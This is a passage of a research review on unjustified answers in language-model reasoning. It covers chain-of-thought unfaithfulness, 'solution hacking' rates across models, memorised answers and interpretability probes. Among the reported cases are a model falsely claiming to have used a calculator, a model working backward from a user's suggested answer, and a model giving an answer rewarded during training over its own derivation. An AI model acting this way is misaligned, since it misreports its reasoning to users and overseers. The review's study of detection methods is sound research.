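The benchmark compares eleven detection methods by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful cases that the method flags. A perfect score is 100. LLM judges did best overall. One judge, based on the work of Arcuschin and colleagues, scored between 68 and 79 on text from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the subject, but only between 42 and 55 on text from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of this drop occurs because Gemini wrote fewer unfaithful chains of thought, and even random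 guessing gets a lower F1 score when there are fewer cases to find.

In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) reanalysed the benchmark by separating correct answers from wrong ones. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, score how unfaithful each chain of thought seemed, without showing it the correct answer. They calculated how often an unfaithful example received a higher score than a faithful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. GPT-4o mini reached 0.83 on correct answers but only 0.68 on wrong ones.

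The judge was weakest on wrong answers, which made up 69% of the unfaithful examples. Because unfaithfulness was concentrated there, pooling right and wrong answers also inflates the scores of detection methods. Predicting unfaithfulness only from whether an answer was wrong scored about 0.70, which matched or beat every method except the judge.

The automatic methods that needed less compute did not measurably beat chance on wrong answers. One used a small language model to count the steps that the earlier text did not entail. It had some success on correct answers, but mostly because longer solutions contain more steps to count.

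These results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues, whose judges did very well on wrong answers, because the two studies set different tasks. Sun and colleagues only needed their judges to notice that something was wrong with a solution, and a wrong answer is a strong clue to that. The judges in Angdembay and colleagues' study had to distinguish an openly mistaken calculation from reasoning that hides how the model got its answer, which is harder because the wrong answer doesn't help. Telling a wrong terminal guess from an honest miscalculation requires this harder distinction.

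The 0.68 comes from one small judge with one prompt, so a stronger judge might do better. The annotators probably also knew which answers were wrong, which could have influenced their labels.

### Can a model catch its own unsupported steps?

Reasoning models often check their work as they go, but this catches few unsupported steps. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how few in *ARBOR*, using puzzles where a program can work out what follows at every point. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba reasoning model, on logic-grid puzzles, planning problems and the 24 Game, in which players combine four numbers to make 24.

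One system first uses a language model to translate each written step into a standard form, such as deriving a fact, making an assumption or checking a result. An ordinary program then records what the solution has established and tests whether each new step follows from it. In one logic-grid solution, a model split the puzzle into two cases and later derived a result that contradicted the assumption of the case it was working on. That line looks correct to a reader who doesn't remember the assumption, which was made 24 steps earlier.

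On all three tasks, the model's own checks caught fewer than a third of the results that did not follow. When it checked a result a second time, it changed its verdict in under 5% of cases. Most wrong answers rested on at least one result that did not follow, and few correct answers did. A line such as "let me verify" is therefore weak evidence that the answer has support.

Li and colleagues also had four annotators review the steps different methods had flagged. The annotators confirmed 78% of the steps the new system flagged as unsupported, but only 9% of those flagged by a process reward model. Keeping track of what a solution has established helps detect unsupported steps. But the approach only works when a program can represent every state of the problem, and Li and colleagues say mathematical proofs are outside its scope.

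### What does a machine-checked proof settle?

Proof checkers such as Lean avoid the weaknesses of LLM judges. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. The checker accepts the proof only if every inference follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results, so it rejects a faulty proof even when the answer is right.

In the age problem, the theorem would be that if Ben is four years younger than Ana and their ages in six years add up to 40, then Ana is 16. Lean would accept the model's line 4 = 4 as true but report that the claim about Ana's age was still unproved. Adding the equation for the total would complete the proof. Lean also lets an author mark a missing step with a placeholder, but it warns that the proof is incomplete.

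In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a formal checker rejected a step that LLM judges accepted. The model had to derive that something was "controlled". It cited the facts that the thing was operational and had dispensers, but not the rule that connects those facts to the conclusion. The LLM judges probably filled in the rule themselves. A human reader might reasonably have done the same, since the rule was available in the problem. Formal checkers reject such omissions, which is why formal proofs usually spell out much more than ordinary ones.

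A complete proof that Lean accepts fully supports the answer, provided that the formal theorem matches the original problem. Lean cannot check this match, so someone still has to compare the two. For example, a model that misread the seven-sided polygon as a six-sided one could give a valid proof that there are 14 ways to cut it.

A machine-checked proof also doesn't show how the model found the answer. The theorem normally has to contain the value, so the model must write down 42 before it can prove that 42 is right. It could have calculated the number, recalled it or guessed it. Lean could then confirm it by checking all 1,001 ways to pick four diagonals and counting those in which no two cross, but the proof would be the same however the model got 42. To find that out, researchers have to test the model itself, for example by cutting its reasoning short to see whether it already gives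 42.

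## How often does it happen?

Estimates of the share of correct answers that are unjustified range from about 1% to more than 90%, depending on the problems, the models and what researchers count as unjustified. An early count was near the low end. In 2022, Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which LaMDA, a Google model, answered a school-level word problem correctly. They list one answer as correct by chance in their appendix but mention two in their main text.

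Those problems needed only a few steps of arithmetic. Ren and colleagues studied solution hacking on much harder ones, using 3,528 solutions by eleven models in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

### What counts as solution hacking?

In their definition, a solution is hacked if its answer is correct but a shortcut replaces the reasoning that the problem is meant to test. They apply three criteria:

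- The shortcut must replace an essential step. Guessing an incidental value along the way does not count.
- It must avoid the ability that the problem tests. An unusual method is acceptable if experts would recognise it as a proper way to solve the problem.
- The remaining reasoning must fail to establish the answer independently. Typically, it shows only that a candidate fits some of the conditions.

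The same technique can therefore be a hack in one solution and legitimate in another. For example, a numerical calculation is fine for checking a result the model has already derived, but not for replacing the derivation.

Solution hacking overlaps with unjustified final answers, but a hacked solution can still justify its answer. In one problem, the model had to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the search replaced the intended number theory. But a whole number can be split into primes in only one way, so a match proves the answer, provided that the six numbers really are prime.

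### How reliable is the count?

Ren and colleagues used an automatic judge to count hacked solutions and compared its verdicts with those of experts. For the comparison, they collected 300 solutions by three models, deliberately including many that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Twenty-one specialists with doctorates labelled the solutions as hacked or clean without seeing the judge's verdicts. Only one specialist read each solution, so the labels can't be used to measure how often two experts would disagree.

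The final judge combines the votes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. It flags a solution if at least two of them label it hacked. No model votes on its own solutions, so in those cases both of the other models must label the solution hacked. Each model receives the problem and the solution but not the reference answer.

The judge found 61% of the hacks the experts had identified, missing 40 of 103. It also wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 solutions the experts considered clean. Its misses outnumber its false alarms, so Ren and colleagues treat all their rates as lower bounds.

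This is reasonable where hacks are common but less certain where they are rare. Suppose that only 10 of 100 solutions were hacked. With the same error rates, the judge would catch about 6 of them, wrongly flag about 15 others and report a rate of 21%. Its false alarm rate must be lower on easy problems, where it flagged only 2.2% of solutions. When the researchers used the expert labels to correct the earlier judge's results for three strong models, the estimates rose in every subject, for example from 21% to about 38% in chemistry. The rates are therefore probably too low overall, but a low rate for a single model could be too high.

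Like the judges that Sun and colleagues tested, the judges in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) often overlooked deleted steps. They accepted 78% to 99% of solutions that lacked a required step, although a reader could sometimes infer the missing step from the rest of the solution.

### Harder problems and different subjects

Ren and colleagues compared three levels of difficulty. The easy problems came from textbooks and the lower levels of a standard mathematics benchmark. The middle level consisted mostly of competition problems. The hardest came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions that experts wrote to challenge current models. This table shows the percentage of solutions that the judge flagged:

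| Problems | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Competition | 38.3 | 15.9 | 32.5 | 28.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.3 | 26.9 | 39.4 | 37.4 |

These are shares of all solutions, including those with wrong answers. The definition of solution hacking covers only correct answers, but the judge checks every solution for shortcuts, without information about which answers are correct.

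Part of the increase comes from the choice of models. The two harder levels include results from weak models such as GPT-4.1, while the easy level includes only leading models. If we count only the strongest version in each model family, the rate still rises with difficulty, from 2.2% to 16.1% to 26.3%.

The form of the answer may also matter. The judge flagged 16% of solutions to PHYBench, a difficult physics benchmark, but 42% of solutions to the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names of substances are easier to guess and check than formulas, but they have not shown that this causes the difference.

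The type of shortcut also varies by subject. In physics, 66% of the hacks were formula guesses, in which the model stated the crucial formula instead of deriving it. In chemistry, 60% were answer guesses, usually a compound that the model remembered and then checked against the data. The hacks in mathematics were more varied, and about a quarter were searches or extrapolated patterns. The judge's recall was 76% in mathematics, 58% in physics and 44% in chemistry, so the chemistry rates are probably the most understated.

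### Does it change which model is better?

On the two harder levels, the share of correct answers that were hacked ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. To show the effect on benchmark scores, Ren and colleagues calculate a derivation-adjusted accuracy, which counts an answer only if it is correct and the solution is not hacked:

adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − hacked share of correct answers).

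GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the problems correctly, and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 answered 46.9% correctly. However, 21.0% of GPT-5.5's correct answers were hacked, compared with 11.0% of Kimi-K3's. Excluding hacked answers puts Kimi-K3 ahead, with an adjusted accuracy of 41.7% (46.9% × 0.89) compared with 38.0% (48.1% × 0.79) for GPT-5.5.

| Model | Correct answers | Hacked share of correct answers | Correct and not hacked |
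|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The reversal shows how much shortcuts can affect a ranking, but it does not establish that Kimi-K3 is the better reasoner. With about 320 solutions per model, the adjusted scores differ by only about 12 problems, and chance or judging mistakes could account for that gap. Kimi-K3 also produced no response to 7.2% of the problems because its reasoning ran too long. Gemini's low rate needs some caution as well, because Gemini is one of the three judges, and its own solutions were flagged only if the other two agreed.

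Newer models do not always take fewer shortcuts. Ren and colleagues compared successive versions within three model families on a shared set of problems, using one outside judge for each family. The share of all solutions that were hacked fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell from 50.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4% for Opus 4.7, then rose to 35.2% for Opus 4.8. These figures come from a neutral prompt, and an instruction that forbids shortcuts lowers the rates.

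### How many of the hacks are terminal guesses?

Ren and colleagues sorted 682 hacked solutions by strategy. Combining their figures for the three subjects gives the following shares:

| Strategy | Share of hacks | What the reader can see |
|---|---|---|
| Formula guessing | 43% | A formula without a derivation, often followed by sound calculation |
| Answer guessing | 29% | A candidate answer, with at most a partial check |
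| Numerical search or enumeration | 11% | The candidates that the model tried |
| Pattern guessing | 6% | The cases from which the model extrapolated |
| Other | 11% | Various, such as solving a simpler problem instead |

Answer guessing is closest to a terminal guess. The model writes down a value that its earlier work did not produce, and any check shows only that the value is possible. The guess is terminal if it follows a failed attempt, as when a model gets stuck and guesses a small solution. An answer that the model recalls in its first line, such as a compound, is also unjustified, but it is not a terminal guess because no derivation has failed.

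When a model finds its answer by numerical search or enumeration, the written work shows where the answer came from. The answer may still lack support, for example if the model stops at the first candidate that works, but a reader can see what remains to be checked. Pattern guessing is similar, since the reader can see the cases behind the general claim.

A guessed formula usually appears in the middle of a solution. The model may then substitute the right numbers and calculate correctly, so the last line follows from the one before it and the unjustified step comes earlier. A guessed formula counts as a terminal guess only if the model uses it after its derivation fails and gives the result as its answer.

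The categories do not record whether an earlier attempt failed, so we cannot use them to count terminal guesses. They are also uncertain, since an expert and the earlier judge chose the same category for only 48% of the 67 solutions that both considered hacked.

### Why does a set of hard cases give higher rates?

Mang and colleagues gave four leading models of 2025 a challenge set of 32 mathematics questions. Each model answered each question once, and people then read the solutions.

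| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers with unsound reasoning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

The researchers chose these questions because a much smaller model had answered each one correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. This selects questions whose answers can be reached without a proper solution, and excludes any that the small model solved soundly even once. Both effects raise the measured rate of unjustified answers.

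The results therefore show that stronger models can have the same problem, but not how often they have it on ordinary questions. The estimates are also imprecise. GPT-5 had 4 cases in 29, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 31%. The annotators noted that o4-mini often left out steps, which made its reasoning hard to assess and may have raised its rate.

Many of these solutions are flawed in ways other than guessing. One question asks for the last digit of the sum of row 2,023 in a triangular array of numbers. Gemini and Claude calculated the last digits for the first rows, noticed that row 21 matched row 1, and claimed without proof that the digits repeat. The claim is true, because the sum of row *n* is 2ⁿ − *n* and its last digit repeats every 20 rows, but one matching digit does not prove it. In another question, about two rectangles with corners on the same line, all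 four models overlooked some of the possible orders of those corners.

### Recent models on physics problems

*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for 39 models, including the newest in these studies, on 75 graduate- or research-level problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework physicists use to describe particles and forces. Claude Opus 5 compared each answer with the model's own derivation and labeled the response in one of three ways: the derivation supports the answer, it does not support it, or there is too little derivation to tell.

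On average, 7.2% of the correct answers had a derivation that did not support them. Liu and colleagues call these responses unfaithful, but the label is about validity, or whether the answer follows from the text. Meta's Llama models had rates of roughly 20% to 40%, while several of the strongest models were close to zero.

One of the unsupported answers came from Claude Opus 4.6. The problem asks for the central charge of a theory, a number *c* that here depends on a parameter λ. The model's written calculation simplifies to *c* = 2 for every λ. The model then refers to "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)" and writes *c* = −12λ² + 12λ − 2, which is correct. Correcting signs could not produce this result, because the written terms can contribute at most 8λ² in magnitude, whatever their signs, and the correct expression needs 12λ². This is a miracle step. The mention of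 references suggests that the model recalled the answer, although we cannot confirm this from the text alone.

The low average excludes the barest guesses because the third label removes them from the count. A model that gave the correct formula with no working would not raise its rate. The judge also matched human experts on only 73% of the 60 responses compared, so it is too inaccurate to measure rates of a few percent precisely.

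Finally, the problems were easy for the best models. Twelve models answered more than 95% of them correctly, and GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026, answered all 75 correctly. A model that can solve nearly every problem rarely has a derivation fail. Models with near-zero rates here could therefore have much higher rates on problems they cannot solve, as Ren and colleagues' comparison by difficulty suggests.

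Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, used harder physics questions and found an even lower rate. They collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of these, 154 had correct answers, and 24 of the 154 contained an error. In most of the 24, the error was in a side remark, in an approach that the model later repaired or abandoned, or in a calculation that did not affect the result. Only two of the 154 (1.3%) lacked a valid argument for the answer.

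In one of the two cases, the question was whether a particular resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player attaches a mute. The model argued instead that an amplitude would fall. The mute's added mass also lowers the frequency, so "down" was correct.

Much of the contrast with other studies comes from how they define an error. Yeadon and colleagues looked for false statements and did not count a plausible claim as an error just for lacking a proof. They would accept a correct formula that the model simply asserts, but it could count as a hack under Ren and colleagues' criteria. They also removed questions that mainly required recalling a fact. The two studies are closer than their headline figures suggest, because Ren and colleagues found that three strong models hacked only 5.2% of their correct physics answers on the harder problems.

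### The missing wrong answers

Most of these rates, including the Putnam rates of 0.9% to 24.4%, are shares of correct answers. Researchers focus on correct answers because benchmarks already give wrong ones no credit, so only correct ones can inflate a score. But this leaves out wrong guesses. Two models that guess equally often could therefore have very different rates if one guesses better or is tested on problems whose answers are easier to guess.

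The judge in Ren and colleagues' study examined wrong answers as well as correct ones. Out of every 100 solutions by GPT-4.1, about 60 used a shortcut. Only about 10 of the 100 had correct answers, and just over 4 of those used a shortcut. The other 56 shortcuts were among the 90 wrong answers, or about 62% of them. Counting shortcuts only in correct answers would therefore miss more than nine-tenths of GPT-4.1's shortcuts.

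The same calculation gives a rate of 46% for Claude Opus 4.8's wrong answers, about twice the rate for its correct ones. For GPT-5.5, the two rates are nearly equal, at 23% and 21%. The judge's errors affect these figures, which count searches and guessed formulas as well as terminal guesses.

Studies of wrong answers usually don't sort them by whether the final answer was justified. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions by LaMDA and divided them into near misses and major misunderstandings, with no category for guesses. Li and colleagues found that most wrong answers to their puzzles depended on a result that did not follow, but that result could be an ordinary mistake in the middle of a solution.

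*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) used an automatic critic to apply the same standard to 195 pairs of solutions, each pair containing one correct and one wrong answer. The critic judged only 12 of the solutions with correct answers to be supported, which is the source of the highest estimate, and rejected all 195 with wrong answers. These rejections do not separate guesses from failed calculations. To count wrong terminal guesses, researchers would have to record whether the derivation had visibly failed before the model gave its answer, and none of these studies does so.

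## Where does the unsupported value come from?

When a derivation fails, the value in the last line must come from somewhere else. Anthropic published a clear example of such a failure in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the report that accompanied the model's release. The model was evaluating an integral, I, and derived

I = π²/3 − 4(π²/12 − I/4).

Multiplying out the bracket gives I = π²/3 − π²/3 + I, or I = I. The model identified this as a tautology, and the published transcript stops there. Any number the model gave after that did not come from this equation.

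### Five possible sources

Suppose a model tries to count the ways to cut a seven-sided polygon, but its count breaks down and it writes 42 anyway. The number could have come from at least five sources. Some of the evidence that would distinguish them involves the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

| Source | How it could produce 42 | Evidence that would point to it |
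|---|---|---|
| Recall | The model memorized the answer | It gives 42 without any working, and still gives 42 after a change to the problem makes that wrong |
| Estimate | It knows that the total is a multiple of seven and at least 35, and picks a likely value | Its wrong guesses also have these properties, and they change with the numbers in the problem |
| Answer formed before writing | It settled on 42 before the first step, and the working never got there | Researchers can read the answer from its activations beforehand, and altering them changes the answer |
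| Value in the prompt | The user mentioned that a friend got 42 | The answer changes when the friend's answer does |
| Chance | It picked a number | Repeated attempts give scattered values, which are right about as often as random draws |

Changing the problem is a good test for recall. For example, a seven-sided polygon can be cut into triangles along its diagonals in 42 ways. If one particular diagonal that cuts off a single triangle is banned, the answer falls to 28, because the remaining six-sided polygon can be cut in 14 ways and so 14 of the 42 cuttings use that diagonal. A model that still answers 42 is probably recalling the original answer.

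The sources can overlap. An answer formed before writing may be a memory, an estimate or a copy of something in the prompt, so researchers who find it early learn when the model reached it but not how. Any of the five sources could produce a correct answer. Wrong answers can be more useful for identifying the source, because a false memory and a poor estimate usually give different values.

Chance matters most when a model makes many attempts. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so one random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, but 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Mang and colleagues estimated that, with 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 exam, their small Qwen model would get at least one correct answer on about 58% of the problems but at least one sound solution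 on only about 27%. The model does not guess at random, so chance may not explain the whole gap. Still, a single correct answer among so many attempts is little evidence of how the model reached it.

### Can the model answer without reasoning?

Mang and colleagues also tested whether their model could produce correct answers without written steps. They made it give only a final answer and used beam search, which keeps track of the most probable continuations, to list 64 candidates. They checked whether the correct answer was on the list.

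It was there for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems on which the model had written a miracle step, and 63% for those on which its solutions had other kinds of flaws.

This pattern is consistent with recall. A model that can produce an answer without deriving it can still write that answer after its derivation fails. The other kinds of flawed solution depend less on recall, because their written method does lead to the stated answer.

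Mang and colleagues conclude that the model probably memorized some answers during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast collection of text. They argue against three other explanations. The problems were probably too hard to solve without writing anything down, since the model was right less than 20% of the time on competition problems even with written reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the results, because 64 random numbers between 0 and 999 would include the right answer only 6.4% of the time. Using cues in the problem to narrow the possibilities should work much worse on OlympiadBench, a benchmark whose answers include formulas and functions, yet the researchers found a comparable rate there.

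The weak point is the number of candidates. A model gives only one answer when it writes a solution, and it would not normally give the one that is 60th on a list. A list of 64 could also include many good estimates.

The candidate answers that the paper prints for individual AIME problems look at least partly like estimates. In one problem, two players take tokens from a stack, and the solver has to find the number of stack sizes up to 2,024 for which the second player can always win. The correct answer is 809, about two-fifths of 2,024. The model's candidates include 1,012, 675, 506 and 404, which are about a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of 2,024. Another problem involves a circle of radius 13, and its answer is 468, or 13 × 36. All but one of the printed candidates for that problem are multiples of 13.

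Mang and colleagues observe that the candidates are specific to each problem, and take this as a sign that the model is drawing on relevant knowledge. But the model could have relevant knowledge without remembering the answer. For example, it could produce the first list if it had worked out only that the answer was likely to be a simple fraction of 2,024.

Some of the gap between 83% and 63% could also be due to chance. The researchers' taxonomy contained only 21 solutions with miracle steps, so the 83% probably rests on few problems. The taxonomy also excluded wrong guesses, which could explain more of the gap, because the exclusion favours problems whose answers the model can reach directly, from memory or by estimation.

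Mang and colleagues describe the link between miracle steps and memorization as correlational because they compared groups of problems without changing what the model had memorized. They accept that simplicity, guessability and estimation may all contribute. Recall is also unlikely to be the only source, since Arcuschin and colleagues found shortcuts in solutions to Putnam problems that were newer than the model's training data.

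### What happens inside a model when it guesses?

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) takes a more direct approach by examining the computation that produces the value in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024.

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore built a replacement model, which approximates the original using 30 million components called features. Many features correspond to something recognizable, such as the state of Texas or the intention to write a particular word. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features influenced one another and the next word, and drew the result as a diagram called an attribution graph. They tested the graph by suppressing some of its features in the original model and checking whether the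 output changed as expected.

The researchers compared the graph with the written steps in three cases. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The graph contained a calculation of the square root of 64, so the written step matched the computation.

In the second case, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the graph and concluded that the model was probably guessing.

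The researchers could not rule out a computation that their method had missed. For example, the model might have used the fact that cosines are often close to 1 or −1. About 29% of angles have a cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9, although those values make up only a tenth of the possible range. A guess that favoured those values would be a crude estimate of the cosine.

In the third case, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but this time the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and gotten 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 5 × 0.8 = 4. In the graph, the model worked backward from the user's answer. Features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 activated a feature for 4/5 = 0.8, which led the model to write 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning because the model adjusted its steps to reach the suggested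 answer.

With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 could pass for a rounded result. The rest of the working follows from 0.8, so the unsupported value is in the middle of the solution and not at the end, as with the guessed formulas that Ren and colleagues counted.

Two experiments support this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the model consistently wrote working that led to the new answer. In the square-root problem, by contrast, it always got 8 as the square root of 64 and reached the correct final answer, although it sometimes second-guessed itself.

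The evidence is stronger for working backward than for guessing. Lindsey and colleagues found a mechanism for working backward and showed that interfering with it changed the output. Their evidence for guessing is only that they didn't find a calculation, and their method often misses things. They estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are successes.

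The method is also limited because its replacement model only approximates the original and its graphs do not show how the model decides which earlier words to draw on. The researchers could therefore trace how the suggested 4 became 0.8, but not why the model used the suggestion. They also wrote the prompts themselves and had a clear idea of what they would find. The three cases show that a model can invent a value in these ways, but not how often it does.

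### Was the answer there before the first step?

In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for answers that were already fixed before a model began to write. They tested five small models from Google and Alibaba on four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible or whether a description of a historical event contains an anachronism. None was a reasoning model, but all wrote out their steps when asked.

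The researchers recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning started. They then sorted the recordings by the answer that the model went on to give, and calculated

**w** = (average activations before "yes") − (average activations before "no").

The result, **w**, is a direction in the space of possible activations. It serves as a simple probe, a classifier that reads information from a model's activations. The more closely the activations for a new question align with **w**, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes".

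The researchers scored each probe by how often it ranked a question the model would answer "yes" above one the model would answer "no", so random guessing would score 0.5. The probes scored between 0.81 and 1.00 on the questions about sports, anachronisms and social behaviour, with most above 0.9, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles.

The logic puzzles were also the task where written reasoning helped most. For example, reasoning raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B from 65% to 90% on the puzzles, but made almost no difference on anachronisms. The answer was generally harder to read in advance when the model needed its written steps to find it.

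A probe can predict an answer without having found what causes it. To test for a cause, Cox and colleagues used steering, which means altering a model's activations while it runs. On questions the model had answered correctly, they added a multiple of **w** to its activations at every token it wrote, to push it towards the opposite answer. This reversed more than half of the answers. An equally strong push in a random direction reversed fewer, and it reversed some only because any strong push damages a model's reasoning.

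The reasoning accompanying the reversed answers went wrong in different ways. In one puzzle, Mya finished a golf tournament below Ada, and Mel finished above Ada. After steering, the model wrote that Mel finishing above Ada "means Ada finished above Mel", and so agreed that Ada came first. This is a confabulation, since the model invented a false premise that supports the answer. In another puzzle, the model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. This is a non-entailment, since the conclusion does not follow from the stated reasoning, as with an unjustified final answer.

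In a sample of 200 steered responses, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini classified 47 as confabulations only, 40 as non-entailments only, and 108 as both. It classified the other five as sound, which must be a mistake, because all the answers were wrong.

The experiment shows that something other than the written steps can determine an answer. Cox and colleagues point in particular to the non-entailments, where the premises stay correct and only the conclusion changes. But they kept steering the model while it wrote, so they did not show that its state before the first step was enough to determine the answer.

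A yes-or-no answer is also very different from a number such as 42. Cox and colleagues suggest that their probes detect general concepts, such as "implausible", that imply the answer to a particular question. Such a concept could not supply the value of an integral.

The results were weaker for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. The probe scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect on any task. The researchers suggest that reasoning models rely more on what they write. But this way of steering may not work on such models, so the experiment does not rule out early answers in them.

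### Can researchers detect an answer taken from a hint?

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied answers that come from the prompt. They gave multiple-choice questions to three small models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with its thinking turned on. Each model answered every question once without a hint, and then again with hints towards each option. Some hints presented the option as an expert's choice, others as the model's own earlier answer, and the rest put it in a tag labelled as the correct choice.

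The researchers called a model's reasoning motivated if it chose an option only when the hint pointed to it, and called the response aligned if it chose that option with or without the hint. A user who sees only the hinted response cannot easily tell the two apart, because the final answer is the same. The researchers made this harder by leaving out responses that mentioned the hint.

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to identify which option the hint had pointed to. In one test with Qwen, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance level of 25% in the middle, and 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

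That is plausible, but the hint stays in the prompt, and the model can attend to it at any point. The low accuracy in the middle only means that the probe could not detect the hint in the activations there. The probes could also identify the hinted option when the model rejected it, so the activations can contain information about a hint that does not determine the answer.

The researchers used other probes for a more useful task, separating motivated responses from aligned ones. They compared these probes with GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the prompt, the full reasoning and the answer. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, and probes applied before the reasoning began did about as well as it did.

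In a harder test, the early probes had to distinguish the motivated cases from all the others, including those in which the model later rejected the hint. They scored between 0.65 and 0.82, on the same kind of scale that Cox and colleagues used. A model's activations before it starts writing therefore help predict whether it will adopt a hint, but not with certainty.

A larger model might have found more in the text than GPT-5 nano did, so the results do not show that reading activations is always better than reading the reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin also did not alter the activations, and they leave open whether the patterns their probes detect cause the model to follow the hint. Most mathematics problems come without a suggested answer, so these findings are most relevant when a user proposes a value or the question lists the options.

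### When a remembered answer overrides the working

The clearest evidence of recall comes from a case where the remembered answer was wrong. While training Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes switched back and forth between two answers to a problem. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and had also seen it in Claude Opus 4.5.

In the published example, the model had to find the area S of a triangle. It derived −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but wrote 48. It identified the mistake, calculated 24 again and wrote 48 again. It also wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident." At the end of its response, it derived 24 correctly but gave 48 as the final answer.

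Anthropic attributes this to an error in the training data. The correct answer is 24, but the answer key had 48, so the model earned a higher reward for writing 48. Anthropic often saw answer thrashing on problems with a wrong answer key. It believes the model had memorized the rewarded answer, which then conflicted with its own calculation.

Two checks of the model's activations support this explanation. The researchers used an attribution graph to trace the final 48 back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. They also applied an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, to a token in the problem statement, and its description included "the standard answer is 48".

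The wrong answer 48 is better evidence of recall than a miracle step that gives the correct answer, because it matches a known error in the training data and the model would write it before doing any work. In the token game, the model could have listed 809 as a candidate from either memory or a good estimate. A slip with the factor of ½ could explain 48 appearing once, since 48 is twice 24, but not why the model kept returning to it after correcting itself.

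The 48 is an unjustified final answer because the line before it gives 24. The derivation succeeded, so the 48 is not a terminal guess. An unsupported value can therefore replace a good result as well as fill in for a missing one.

Anthropic did not see this behaviour in pilot tests of normal use, and does not expect it to be common outside training. But the conflict was visible only because the answer key was wrong. If training can make a model memorise a wrong answer, it can presumably make it memorise a right one too. If the model recalled that right answer after a failed derivation, it would have no competing result, so no conflict would be visible.

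## Does the final answer depend on the written steps?

In the triangle problem, Claude Opus 4.6 derived 24 but answered 48, so its derivation did not decide its answer. When the derivation and the answer agree, researchers have to test whether the answer depends on the written steps. They change or remove some of the steps, let the model finish, and check whether its answer changes.

For example, one model might add 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14 to count the ways to cut the polygon, while another writes the same sum after recalling that the answer is 42. If a researcher changes the first 14 to 15 and asks for the answer again, the first model should output 43 and the second should still output 42.

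### Four ways to disturb a chain of thought

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces four tests of this kind and illustrates them with 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. In the undisturbed solution, the model writes out 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, calculates 120 and gives 120 as the answer.

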